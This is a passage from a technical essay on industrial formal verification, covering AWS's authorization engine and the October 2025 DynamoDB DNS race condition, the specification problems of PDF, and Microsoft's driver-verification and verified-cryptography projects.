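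The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS put it into service in early 2024. AWS then ran the old engine in the background for another month and found no differences. The average time per decision fell by 65%, which the team describes as a threefold improvement. Cook reports a smaller drop of 50%.

Few organizations could test a specification this thoroughly. At a billion requests a second, AWS handles 10¹⁵ requests in under 12 days. A company with a million requests a day would need more than two million years, and after one year it would have only 365 million comparisons. It could probably find common errors but might miss very rare ones. Scale therefore helped AWS get the specification right as well as pay for the proof. The method also needs an old system whose behaviour everyone accepts as correct, which a company building something new does not have.

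AWS faced a similar problem when it wanted to analyse several policies together. Suppose Ace, a user in account 111, asks for a photo that belongs to account 222. The photo's policy gives access to account 111 without naming Ace, and Ace's policy allows him to read the photo. AWS grants the request because account 111 can pass its permission on to Ace. A tool that checked whether each policy separately allowed Ace would wrongly predict a refusal. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) found the engine's code too detailed for this analysis and its documentation too general, so they wrote a model with an intermediate level of detail. They compared it with the engine and with a program based on the documentation in about 1,500 test cases. The model's results always matched the engine's, but the program missed two unusual cases, so AWS changed the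 documentation.

### Why a written standard was not enough for PDF

PDF looks like an easier target because an international standard already defines it. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a program called SafeDocs to protect computers from malicious documents. DARPA planned to model data formats in full detail and generate verified parsers from the models (DARPA, *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program*, 2025). A parser is the code that reads a file and turns it into data a program can use.

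Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF. It created a language called DaeDaLus for the purpose and tested the specification on millions of cases. It also worked closely with the PDF Association, the format's industry body. Dodds is proud of the work but says the specification matched neither the behaviour of real PDF readers nor what people think correct behaviour should be. He could not see how to reach a more rigorous version that people would accept.

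One reason was the standard itself, which according to DARPA (2023) consists of 1,000 pages of English and depends on more than 70 other documents, many of which depend on others in turn. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one question that the standard had left open since its first version in 1993. A small image inside a PDF can give its width under the full name "Width" or the abbreviation "W", but the standard did not define what a viewer should do if a file contains both with different values. Galois made a test file with eight images that should all look the same if a viewer always prefers the abbreviations. Six prominent PDF viewers displayed the file in very different ways.

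The market for PDF software makes the problem worse. If a document does not open, people tend to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that created the document, so developers make their readers repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. *Blind Spots* (2023) reports that the standard requires the word "endobj" at the end of each object in a file, but the reader MuPDF sometimes checks only the first letter. Dodds reports that most files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. A formal specification that rejected them all would be precise, but a reader built on it would fail to open many of the documents people have.

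The AWS team could settle any question about its specification by checking what the old engine did. PDF, by contrast, has about 60 viewers, with no common owner who could make one of them the reference. Menon and Woods (2023) observe in *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* that the number of interpretations of a format grows with the number of parsers. Broad agreement on how to interpret the format was therefore the main thing PDF lacked. A written standard could not create that agreement, because developers and users had come to rely on behaviour that the standard did not describe.

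"Failed" is too harsh a word for the project as a whole. By June 2023, SafeDocs researchers had proposed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard, and the international standards body had approved 88 of them. The PDF Association (2023), which took part in the program, expects it to affect the industry profoundly, though it thinks the full benefits will take years. *Daedalus* (2024) reports that testers attacked several PDF parsers and found defects in all except the reference parser, which was built with Galois's language. This does not contradict Dodds, since a parser without defects can still accept different files than other PDF readers do.

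### Can most systems have a specification?

Dodds argues that outside a few domains there is reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. The PDF case alone could not support such a broad conclusion, but he also cites evidence from clients. Asked for a specification of a giant system, some produced two slides and others a 7,000-page document. When Galois found that a system did not match its specification, clients would reply that the difference did not matter, or that they had changed the system six months earlier. Clients often could not say what the system should do in unusual situations, because they had never thought about them. Dodds works for a company that sells formal methods, so he has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

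Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. PDF software developers eventually settled the question about image widths. Their working group could have banned files with conflicting names or made the last value count, but it decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. Galois explains that the least disruptive choice is usually one that fits many existing programs and is simple enough for the others to adopt. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF* likewise reports changes that brought the written standard closer to actual practice. *Standard Principles*, an essay on developing technical standards, argues that writing shared tests alongside a standard has greatly improved both specifications and software. These examples suggest that people can make a vague standard more precise one question at a time.

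The authorization engine is also a partial counterexample. In 2019 it was an old program with incomplete documentation, much like the systems of Galois's clients, yet the team recovered a specification. But the engine had one owner, a narrow task and a policy language that was already formal, and a browser has none of these advantages. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Dodds's claim, that completely specifying most large systems would take more work and agreement than their owners have had reason to seek. It does not show that doing so is impossible.

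### Properties that need no full specification

Many useful proofs need only a partial specification. Dodds's own example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks that ordinary programs contain no memory errors, such as reading data from memory the program has already released. This check doesn't depend on what the program is for, so developers could prove that a browser has no memory errors even though nobody can fully specify a browser.

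A test is a partial specification too. The newsletter Computer Things treats any checkable statement of a requirement as a specification, so a test that requires the largest of 1, 3 and 2 to be 3 would count. A logician might find this usage too loose, but it matches how AWS has worked. The TLA+ specification of DynamoDB described the replication scheme and left out most of the database, and a Zelkova check can establish that outsiders cannot read a file even when nothing specifies what the file is for. In his 2024 talk, Dodds attributes formal verification's successes to careful choices of this kind, including very restricted properties and very small systems.

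Partial specifications can also take much less work to write. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that a specification is much harder to write if it must generate the code or support a proof about the code, because it has to include details that a description of the design can leave out.

A useless system can satisfy a partial property. A program could meet the bank-transfer rule by moving no money, and a policy that denies every request keeps out all outsiders. AWS proved much more about its authorization engine because customers needed it to allow the right requests as well as refuse the wrong ones. An organization with a large, poorly documented product can still prove that certain kinds of failure will not happen, but it should not expect to prove that the product works as intended.

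Even a partial property, such as a rule for an AI agent, needs terms that people can define. Dodds gives the example of an AI tool that designs chemicals and must never produce one that harms people. This rule covers only one kind of failure, but a proof would need a model of chemistry and human biology, an agreed meaning of "harm", and an account of what happens when people combine chemicals that are safe on their own.

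## What the October 2025 DynamoDB outage shows about AWS's own coverage

The successes described so far come from components that AWS chose to model or verify. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in a component that AWS had not modelled cut off access in Northern Virginia to DynamoDB, the database whose replication scheme gave TLA+ its first big success at AWS. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Gergely (2025) reports in *How AWS deals with a major outage* that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat.

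### How the address disappeared

Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which receive requests and pass them on to servers. The right set of addresses changes constantly, so AWS leaves the updates to software. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025), one part of this software, the Planner, writes plans that list load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Each of three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, then applies the plans to Route 53, the AWS service that answers DNS lookups, so updates continue if one Enactor fails.

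Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave a more detailed account in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as a machine-generated transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The three Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one that cannot get the lock waits and tries again. These delays are normally spread evenly among them. On 19 October, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row while the Planner kept producing new plans.

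An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the active one, but only once, before it starts updating DynamoDB's addresses. The table shows how the result of that check went out of date. Howard made up the plan numbers for his slides.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the regional address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the active plan | | An older plan |
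| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Still waits | Starts a clean-up of plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 without a new check | | 110 |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

If the delayed Enactor had applied plan 110 just before the fast one applied plan 145, the newer plan would have replaced it, and the clean-up would have deleted a plan no longer in use. The engineers had expected Enactors to apply slightly old plans now and then, but not one old enough for the clean-up to delete.

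After step 5, a lookup of DynamoDB's name returned no error message and no address. The next plan should have fixed this soon, but every update also saves the previously active plan as a rollback record, and the code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Because Route 53 carries out such an update completely or not at all, this failure blocked the whole update, and no Enactor could install a new plan.

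Engineers therefore had to repair the records by hand. According to Gergely, the team had never needed to do this, because the automation had always worked. They stopped the automation, deleted the broken record and pointed the address at a backup plan. DynamoDB's DNS records were complete again at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, after more than two and a half hours.

### The failures that followed

Most of the disruption came after that repair. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage these leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive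 collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a connection until mid-morning. Another system tests load balancers and takes faulty ones out of service. Its tests failed on healthy equipment whose network settings had not yet arrived, so it removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

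Without the race, none of this would have happened that night. But a model of the Enactors would not have shown that EC2 could get stuck in this way, and another trigger might have had the same effect. EC2's collapse fits Brooker and Desai's description of a "metastable" failure, in which a system cannot recover without intervention even after the original trigger has gone. They write that engineers usually check a model to show that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does, and that these properties do not neatly capture metastable behaviour. AWS increasingly studies such behaviour with simulations instead, though Brooker and Desai consider the available tools immature.

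### Reconstructions in Spin and TLA+

In a TLA+ mailing list thread, *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Andrew Helwer doubted that anybody outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the bug. A day later, *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) presented a simplified model for Spin, another model checker. The model assumes one Planner and two Enactors, and represents Route 53 by a few variables, such as the number of the active plan and whether the address works. Spin found a violation after storing 23,201 states. The violation has four main events: the fast Enactor applies plan 4, its clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2, the slow Enactor applies plan 3, and the clean-up then deletes plan 3. Younas fixed his model by making the problematic steps run without interruption.

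Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, had ChatGPT translate this model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single step, and in that version the race could not occur. It appeared only when Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Once the Planner has issued three plans, the failure he describes takes eight steps:

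1. The slow Enactor receives plan 1.
2. The fast Enactor receives plan 2.
3. It applies plan 2.
4. It cleans up, but plan 1 is not yet old enough to delete.
5. It receives plan 3.
6. It applies plan 3.
7. The slow Enactor finally applies plan 1.
8. The fast Enactor cleans up again and deletes plan 1, which is now active.

The bug that AWS found in DynamoDB's replication scheme before 2015 took 35 steps. Engineers divide models into steps differently, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but eight steps is well within what a model checker can explore.

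The failed translation matters as much as the successful one because an engineer who had modelled the Enactors at design time might also have treated applying a plan as one step, and the model checker would then have reported no problem.

Both reconstructions stop when the active plan disappears, so they leave out why the outage lasted. *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real defect was the code that halted all three Enactors, and that the race only exposed it. According to AWS, an engineer who accidentally deleted the same record would have caused the same outage. Howard agrees that DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly without the rollback problem, but he spent only a few seconds of his talk on it. To find this defect, a model would have to include the rollback record and require that a new plan always takes effect eventually, a property that neither Younas nor Demirbas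 checked.

### Why a design-time model would have missed the race

Howard said AWS had many formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of this system. After the outage, his team built one in TLA+ with the help of Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, starting from old design documents and code comments. The model checker found no race in the original design. The race had been introduced as small details of the code drifted from that design over time. Howard concluded that a formal model at the beginning would not necessarily have helped.

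If the team had checked the original design, the result would have stayed correct for that design however much the code changed. Engineers could still have cited it years later, even though it described a system that AWS no longer ran.

AWS has not said which details changed. Suppose, for example, that the design had required an Enactor to check the age of its plan before updating each address, and a programmer had moved the check to the start to save time. Tests would almost certainly have passed, because the change would matter only after an unusually long delay. Howard said a test of such code might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that causes the failure.

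The risk can also grow if the Planner issues plans faster, even if the Enactors don't change. Suppose the clean-up keeps the latest 20 plans. If the Planner issues one plan a minute, an Enactor must fall 20 minutes behind before its plan is old enough to delete. At ten plans a minute, it only has to fall two minutes behind. These numbers are invented, but Howard said that the race would never have appeared if the Planner had produced fewer plans. Most of the plans dealt with routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited.

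Staff turnover does not seem to explain the drift. Gergely reports that the Enactor software was only about three years old, that many of the engineers who built it still worked at AWS, and that five of them joined the emergency call that night.

Outsiders have some reason to be cautious about AWS's verdict on the original design, because Howard did not say how finely the team's model divides an Enactor's work. Demirbas found that a model that is too coarse hides this race, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design was sound or the model was too simple.

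### Keeping a model in step with the code

AWS already updates some models as its software changes. According to a 2022 company paper, which Markus Kuppe quotes in the mailing-list thread, engineers add new features that affect DynamoDB's replication protocol to the TLA+ specification and check it again. This catches changes that people recognize as important, but it would probably miss what Howard called "little details in the implementation", because nobody would think to update the model for those.

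Another method is to compare the system's logs with the specification, as AWS's tool from 2023 does. In the imagined example, logs that recorded every age check would have shown which ones were missing long before any Enactor fell behind. But engineers would have had to design the logs for this purpose. People had added lines to the real logs over the years for other reasons, and Howard's team had trouble reconstructing the order of events from them.

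After the outage, the team gave Amazon Q the new TLA+ model and the code that had been running that day, and asked where they differed. Some differences were harmless simplifications. For instance, the model works through a fixed queue of plans, whereas the real Planner produces them continuously. Others were critical and had led to the race. The engineers fixed the code and ran the comparison again. They had validated the fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

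Howard called this use of AI "game changing", mainly because customers depend on the running code rather than the model. It is much weaker than a proof, though, because the assistant may overlook a difference. The engineers also knew there was a fault to find. When they used Amazon Q to search the logs for the cause of the outage, it picked out a failure that occurred more than half a minute after the trouble began and was an effect of it.

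*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. Its AI agents write a TLA+ model from existing code, record what the code does when it runs, and repair the model until it allows the recorded behaviour. An agent could pass this check by making the model allow almost anything, so the system also runs a model checker to reject states that should be impossible. It then reproduces each suspected bug in the real code. It found 249 bugs across 48 open-source systems. The researchers have reported 89, of which developers have so far confirmed 68. The group's earlier models of two systems took months to write by hand, so this approach could make it practical to build a new model whenever the code changes.

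Someone must still decide whether a difference between design and code is a mistake. Specula's agents found that the database MongoDB departs from the usual rule that a write counts as committed only once a majority of servers have it in permanent storage. MongoDB can be set to accept copies in memory, which is faster. The agents found this choice in the project's revision history and wrote a weaker rule to match. The choice was deliberate, but a tool that infers rules partly from code could also treat an accidental change as intended.

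### Selective coverage or a case for more models

One reading of the outage is that even the strongest adopter of formal methods verifies only the components it chooses, so claims about "AWS" are claims about those components. Within days of the outage, Felipe (2025) wrote in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* that using TLA+ in DynamoDB does not mean all of it has been checked. Howard's account confirms this. AWS had modelled how DynamoDB copies data but not how customers find the database, and customers need both to work.

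Modeling only some systems is reasonable if a company knows where its risks are, but here the engineers seem to have misjudged them. Felipe suggests that nobody worried about checking and then updating DNS records in separate steps because this had worked for so long. Howard described the Enactors' locking scheme as a disguised consensus algorithm, which is a method for getting several machines to agree on one result. AWS often models such algorithms when it recognizes them. A single outage cannot show how often AWS fails to recognize them, or how many outages its other models have prevented.

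The outage only partly supports wider use of formal methods. They did expose the fault once people applied them, and an engineer could have written the rule that the clean-up must never delete the active plan before the outage happened. A small model breaks that rule in a few steps. But Younas added the rule after rereading AWS's report, and both he and Demirbas set out to reproduce a race they already knew about. Checking AWS's own model of the design revealed nothing wrong, and the team found the critical differences between the model and the code only when it compared the two.

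The outage is therefore better evidence for having engineers keep comparing models with the code than for writing more models at the design stage. It does not show that such comparisons would have caught the race condition in time, or that a model would have been the simplest protection. A check that stopped the clean-up from deleting the active plan might have been enough.

AWS now plans to use formal methods even for systems like DynamoDB's DNS services, according to *How AWS deals with a major outage*. For software that changes often, the upkeep term U in the break-even condition should include the cost of comparing the model with the code after each change.

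## Microsoft's record from device drivers to verified cryptography

If any company can repeat AWS's result, Microsoft should be able to. It started using formal methods on its products about ten years before AWS did, and it resembles AWS more than most companies do, with a large cloud business, its own research laboratory and software that runs on an enormous number of machines. Every network message in its Azure cloud passes through verified code, but Microsoft has also retired a tool that worked well and left its most ambitious proof unfinished.

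### Why Microsoft paid to check drivers

A device driver is the software that connects Windows to a piece of hardware, such as a printer or a network card. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a mistake in one can crash the whole computer. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) explain in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* that users blamed Windows for such crashes, whoever had written the driver. About 500 drivers came on a Windows CD, but crash reports showed that orders of magnitude more were in use. Microsoft already had a certification program and a tool that tested drivers as they ran, but drivers still caused errors. In the break-even condition, L was high, and Microsoft bore much of it as damage to its reputation, often for code it had not written.

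Writing the specification, however, took little work. Drivers communicate with the kernel through a shared interface, which at that time had more than 800 functions, and they must follow rules when they use it. For example, a driver may not release a lock it does not hold. (A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.) Such a rule applies whatever device the driver controls, so Microsoft could write it once and check thousands of drivers against it without specifying what each driver was for. AWS, by contrast, spreads the effort of one proof over many machines.

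Drivers also suited automatic analysis because they were usually shorter than 100,000 lines and most of the rules concerned the order in which a driver calls functions, not the data it handles.

### How SLAM checks a lock

Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani began the SLAM project at Microsoft Research in early 2000. Their method, now usually called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is easiest to follow on a small example. The rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation, and this fragment starts with the lock free:

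```
1  if (x > 0)
2      acquire(lock);
3  count = count + 1;
4  if (x > 0)
5      release(lock);
```

The code is correct, because both tests always give the same answer. But if x is a 32-bit number, it has more than four billion possible values, and a real driver has many such variables. SLAM avoids trying them all:

1. It replaces the program with a simpler one that contains only true-or-false facts. At first the only fact is "the lock is held", which comes from the rule. Line 3 drops out because it does not affect that fact. The tests in lines 1 and 4 become free choices, because the simpler program contains nothing about x.
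2. It searches every path through the simpler program. One path skips line 2 but runs line 5, so it releases a lock that the driver does not hold.
3. It checks whether the real program could take that path. Skipping line 2 requires x ≤ 0, running line 5 requires x > 0, and nothing changes x in between. A theorem prover reports that no value of x meets both conditions, so this is a false alarm.
4. It adds the fact that ruled out the path, "x > 0", to the simpler program and searches again. The two tests must now agree. One remaining path acquires and releases the lock, and the other does neither.

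No path through the simpler program now breaks the rule. Because that program allows everything the real one can do, and possibly more, the real program obeys the rule for every value of x. If line 3 had been x = x + 1, the theorem prover would have found a solution, x = 0, at step 3, and SLAM would have reported a real bug and the path leading to it.

The loop may never finish, because some programs always need another fact. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011), this seldom mattered for drivers, and SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time. SLAM had other, more serious limits. It treated a program as a single sequence of steps, so it could not find a race between two parts of a driver running at the same time. It also could not prove properties that depend on the shape of linked data structures, or handle programs with hundreds of thousands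 of lines.

### From a prototype to Static Driver Verifier

In March 2001 SLAM found its first bug, which a Windows manager had chosen as a test. It then found previously unknown bugs, but a year later only a few experts could use it productively. Analysing a driver on its own requires a model of the rest of Windows, consisting of a main program that calls the driver and a simplified version of each kernel function that the driver calls. At that time the team had only a rough version of this model and a handful of rules.

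In 2002 the Windows division hired two specialists to turn the prototype into a product called Static Driver Verifier. One of them was Byron Cook, who later moved to Amazon. The next few months went badly. The code was fragile, and people in the division disagreed about whether the project had succeeded. The project recovered after a Windows manager helped the team write down how to measure success. One criterion allowed at most one false alarm in every four error reports. By early 2004 six people in the Windows division worked on the tool full time, and the researchers only gave advice.

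Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) observe in *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice* that many success stories in the field depend on one academic who pushes hard and adapts the tools to an industrial partner. SLAM also needed determined researchers, but the Windows division then took over the work and paid for it.

Writing the rules took less expertise than people had feared. A senior manager once complained that developing them required a Ph.D. The team wrote guidelines in 2007, and specialists in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version. Software engineers and interns with no such experience wrote or revised the rest. To check a driver, users had to supply only its existing build script.

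The tool was also accurate. On drivers for the older Windows Driver Model, 90% of the defects it reported were real, and 3.5% of checks gave no result. On drivers for the newer Windows Driver Framework, 98% were real and 0.04% of checks gave no result. The improvement is probably partly because Microsoft wrote the rules for the newer interface while still designing it. If the designers could not express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface. The tool's speed was acceptable. Checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on one eight-core machine.

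During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran Static Driver Verifier on its own drivers and sample drivers after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. At the accuracy rates above, developers would have had to check between six and 30 false alarms to find them. The SLAM developers reported these figures themselves, but they are better evidence than most of what AWS has published, because the tool ran last and so found bugs the other tools had missed. The figures do not show how many bugs the tool itself missed.

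The evidence for the tool is weakest for drivers from other companies, whose bugs were the main reason for the project. The developers had no reliable data on those bugs. At a conference in 2003, almost every attendee who brought a driver found at least one bug in it, but people who take their code to a bug-finding session may not be typical.

A driver that passed could still contain the faults the rules describe. Microsoft's *Introducing Static Driver Verifier* defines a pass as a failure to prove a violation. The result also depends on the hand-written model of Windows. If a real kernel function can return an error but its simplified version in the model never does, the tool never examines what the driver does after that error.

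### Why Microsoft retired the tool

Microsoft has since dropped Static Driver Verifier. Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says the driver development kit for Windows 11 24H2 no longer includes the tool. Microsoft used to require results from Static Driver Verifier, a simpler code checker, or both to certify a driver for Windows servers. It now requires only results from CodeQL, which stores a program's code as a database that developers can query for suspicious patterns.

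CodeQL cannot read the old rules. When Microsoft made the announcement, it had converted some rules from the simpler checker and planned to convert those from Static Driver Verifier later. It admitted that CodeQL could not yet offer the same queries. In a forum thread, *SDV Detected False Positively Acquiring and Releasing of IoRemoveLocks*, a developer thought that CodeQL had a very long way to go before it would be useful for drivers. The thread was about a false alarm from Static Driver Verifier, involving a kind of lock that drivers often acquire in one place and release in another.

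Microsoft's reasons for moving from Static Driver Verifier to CodeQL were mostly about upkeep, and it did not say that the older tool had stopped finding bugs. A dedicated team at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, maintains CodeQL, and outside developers can contribute queries. CodeQL also works on a wider range of driver projects. Only driver checking could justify the cost of maintaining Static Driver Verifier's specialized engine, while CodeQL has many other uses. But a query that finds nothing does not prove that every path through a driver obeys a rule, so Microsoft gave up some assurance in exchange for lower costs and wider coverage. Meta made a similar choice with its Infer tool.

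### Code with proofs, delivered as C

Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016 with the French research institute INRIA, and Carnegie Mellon University joined later. SLAM had checked existing programs against partial rules, but the Everest researchers set the much harder goal of writing new software for secure web connections and proving it correct. In *Project Everest*, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026) explain that attacks such as Heartbleed had exposed serious flaws in the software already in use.

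They wrote most of the code in F*, a programming language in which a function carries its own specification. For an encryption routine, the specification might require three things:

- The input and output occupy separate areas of memory.
- The routine changes nothing except the output area.
- The output is what the mathematical definition of the cipher gives for that input and key.

F* turns these requirements into logical formulas and passes most of them to Z3, an SMT solver. If Z3 cannot prove one, the programmer adds intermediate steps. Once all the proofs succeed, a tool called KaRaMeL removes them and translates the rest of the program into C. For the most speed-critical parts, the researchers used a related tool, Vale, to write and verify assembly code.

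The project's three best-known products prove different things:

| Product | What it does | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Encrypts, signs and hashes data | No memory errors; results that match the mathematical definition; no leaks of secrets through timing, within a model |
| EverCrypt | Offers C and assembly versions of an algorithm through one interface | All versions of an algorithm give the same results, so the library can safely choose the fastest |
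| EverParse | Generates code that reads binary messages | No memory errors; the code follows the format description; for security protocols, nobody can alter a message's bytes without changing its meaning |

An attacker may be able to work out a key from how long a program runs. If a program does extra work whenever a bit of the key is 1, for example, its running time reveals something about the key. HACL* therefore gives secret numbers a special type. Programmers can add or multiply these numbers but cannot use them to choose a branch, to select a position in an array, or in division, because the time a division takes may depend on the numbers. AWS's proof for RSA does not cover running time, so HACL*'s proofs cover more in this respect. However, HACL*'s model covers only what Ahman and colleagues call basic digital side channels, not leaks that arise when a processor predicts which instructions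 will come next and starts on them early.

The translation to C is another weak point, because nobody has proved KaRaMeL itself correct. The researchers found six bugs in it that their checks had missed. Tests exposed one in which the 8-bit calculation (255 + 1) / 2 gave 0 in F* but 128 in C. In F*, 256 wraps round to 0, while C converts the values to a larger integer type before adding. The team has also found 26 bugs in F* that could in principle let it accept a false proof, though only very unusual programs trigger most of them.

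### What the proofs cost

Everest probably took more work than seL4's 25 person-years. It began with 25 researchers and engineers, involved to varying degrees, and a five-year plan, and the team later grew. HACL* has about 212,000 lines of F*, including specifications and proofs, which produce 101,000 lines of C. This ratio of roughly two to one is not directly comparable to the one for AWS's authorization engine, which needed more than four lines of specification and proof for each line of code. The HACL* researchers often wrote and proved a general version of an algorithm once and then generated several specialized C versions from it, each of which adds to the total for C.

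One team member spent more than six months on a library for doubly linked lists, a basic data structure. F* changed so quickly that the team froze HACL* on an old version of the language in 2017, and updating HACL* later took nearly a year. As in AWS's work with Dafny, tiny changes could make proofs fail for no obvious reason, sometimes in code that belonged to a different developer.

In return, the Everest team could release optimizations that others had been afraid to use. Curve25519 is a method that two computers use to agree on a secret key, and in 2017 researchers published a faster way to compute it that relied on new instructions in Intel processors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested but became less enthusiastic after tests revealed several bugs. The Everest researchers then wrote and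 verified a version based on the same idea. It was faster than any other known implementation at the time, and both Firefox and WireGuard now include verified Curve25519 code from the project. This supports AWS's claim that proofs make bolder optimization possible, since outside organizations had hesitated to use the optimization before it was verified.

Verified code could still be slow. The team's first assembly version of AES-GCM, the encryption method behind most secure web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than the version in OpenSSL, a widely used library. The researchers matched OpenSSL's speed only when they copied its design and verified that. One of them spent two days convinced that the original was wrong in a rare case, before finding and proving why it was right.

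### Where the verified code runs

Firefox's security library now takes about 17 algorithms from HACL*. Python adopted much of HACL* after a security flaw was discovered, and the Linux kernel uses the project's Curve25519 code. These organizations had other options, so their decisions are more persuasive than Microsoft's own praise would be. But because the code was free, their decisions show only that it was worth installing, not that the benefits justified the cost of verifying it.

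Most adopters wanted individual parts of the library. An organization could copy a few C files into its own code and maintain them without knowing F*. Nobody outside asked for EverCrypt's automatic choice of the fastest version, because most adopters already had their own way of choosing. Adoption also revealed that the specifications did not fully cover what happens when the computer runs out of memory. Python needed the code to handle that case, so the team revised the code and the proofs.

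EverParse had the largest effect inside Microsoft. In 2018 Barry Bond, an engineer on the Everest team, noticed that verified parsers could protect the Windows kernel from malicious input. The researchers and a Microsoft security team then used records of past vulnerabilities to choose targets, starting with the software that carries network traffic between virtual machines in Azure. Since 2021, EverParse code has checked the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves this software. An error there could let one customer's virtual machine take over the computer it shares with others.

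The work resembled AWS's replacement of its authorization engine. For many of the message formats, the only specification was the behaviour of the old code. The team studied that code, described more than a hundred kinds of message and ran the old and new parsers on the same inputs. The product teams would accept at most a 2% loss in network speed, and the new parsers did better than that. Ahman and colleagues report that the code has run for five years without an incident. This is encouraging, but they do not estimate how many incidents the old code would have caused.

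EverParse also largely avoids the kind of drift that led to the DynamoDB outage. About 5,000 lines of format descriptions produce 30,000 lines of C. When Windows developers change a description, their build system regenerates the C code, and so far nobody has edited it by hand. This keeps the code consistent with the descriptions, though the descriptions can still be wrong.

The project did not reach its original goal. The researchers never attempted to verify the top layer, HTTPS. They verified the part of TLS, the protocol beneath it, that encrypts data once a connection exists, but not the handshake that sets up the connection and agrees on keys. They had working code for the handshake and a detailed proof of its security on paper, but they never connected the two. Ahman and colleagues blame shifting priorities, the pandemic and the range of expertise required, since no single person understood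 every part of the proof. Microsoft used the unverified handshake in early versions of its software for QUIC, a newer internet protocol, and later replaced it with its standard Windows library. A later project, Bert13, combined proofs from several tools to verify a TLS implementation in Rust, partly using Everest's methods and code.

### TLA+ at Azure and the SymCrypt rewrite

Microsoft has also used TLA+ in much the way AWS has. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* includes two papers on Cosmos DB, Azure's globally distributed database. The benefits they report include seeing all the system's possible states together and discovering undocumented behaviour that looked wrong but was correct. Discovering such behaviour helps customers, who may otherwise write programs that fail when the database does something unexpected.

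Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework keeps tamper-resistant records across several computers. Its developers also have a TLA+ specification of the protocol those computers use to agree. They compare logs of what their C++ code does with that specification, a kind of check the DynamoDB team lacked for its DNS software.

Microsoft is now rewriting SymCrypt, its own cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying the new code. It departed from Everest's approach partly because some potential users would have preferred proofs about code in a mainstream language to C generated from F*. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into mathematical functions for a proof assistant, usually Lean, where proof engineers show that the functions give the right results. The programmers do not have to add anything to their code for the proof. Rust's restrictions on how programs share memory also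 spare the proof engineers much of the reasoning about memory that made Everest's proofs slow. AWS took a similar approach with the Nitro Isolation Engine. In June 2026 Ahman and colleagues described the SymCrypt work as still under way, so it is too early to count it as a success.

### How Microsoft's projects differ from AWS's

| Work | Who started it | Who looks after the rules or proofs | What customers see | Status in 2026 |
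|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Driver Verifier | Microsoft Research | The Windows division, from 2004 | A tool for driver developers | Retired |
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Microsoft Research and academic partners | Mostly researchers; adopters take the C code | Nothing directly | In use and still under development |
| EverParse in Azure | The Everest team, with Microsoft's security and networking teams | Researchers and Windows engineers | Nothing directly | In use |
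| AWS's TLA+ models and Zelkova | Engineers inside AWS | AWS | Zelkova's answers about access policies | In use |

Each Microsoft success had some of the conditions that helped AWS. Static Driver Verifier addressed costly failures and checked a well-defined interface using rules that applied to thousands of programs. HACL* had small components, precise mathematical definitions and users who cared about speed. But the benefits went to organizations that paid nothing, so research budgets had to cover the proofs, as they did for seL4. EverParse came closest to AWS's situation because it protected a small component that handled enormous traffic. There was also an old version to compare it with, and a single company would bear the cost of a failure.

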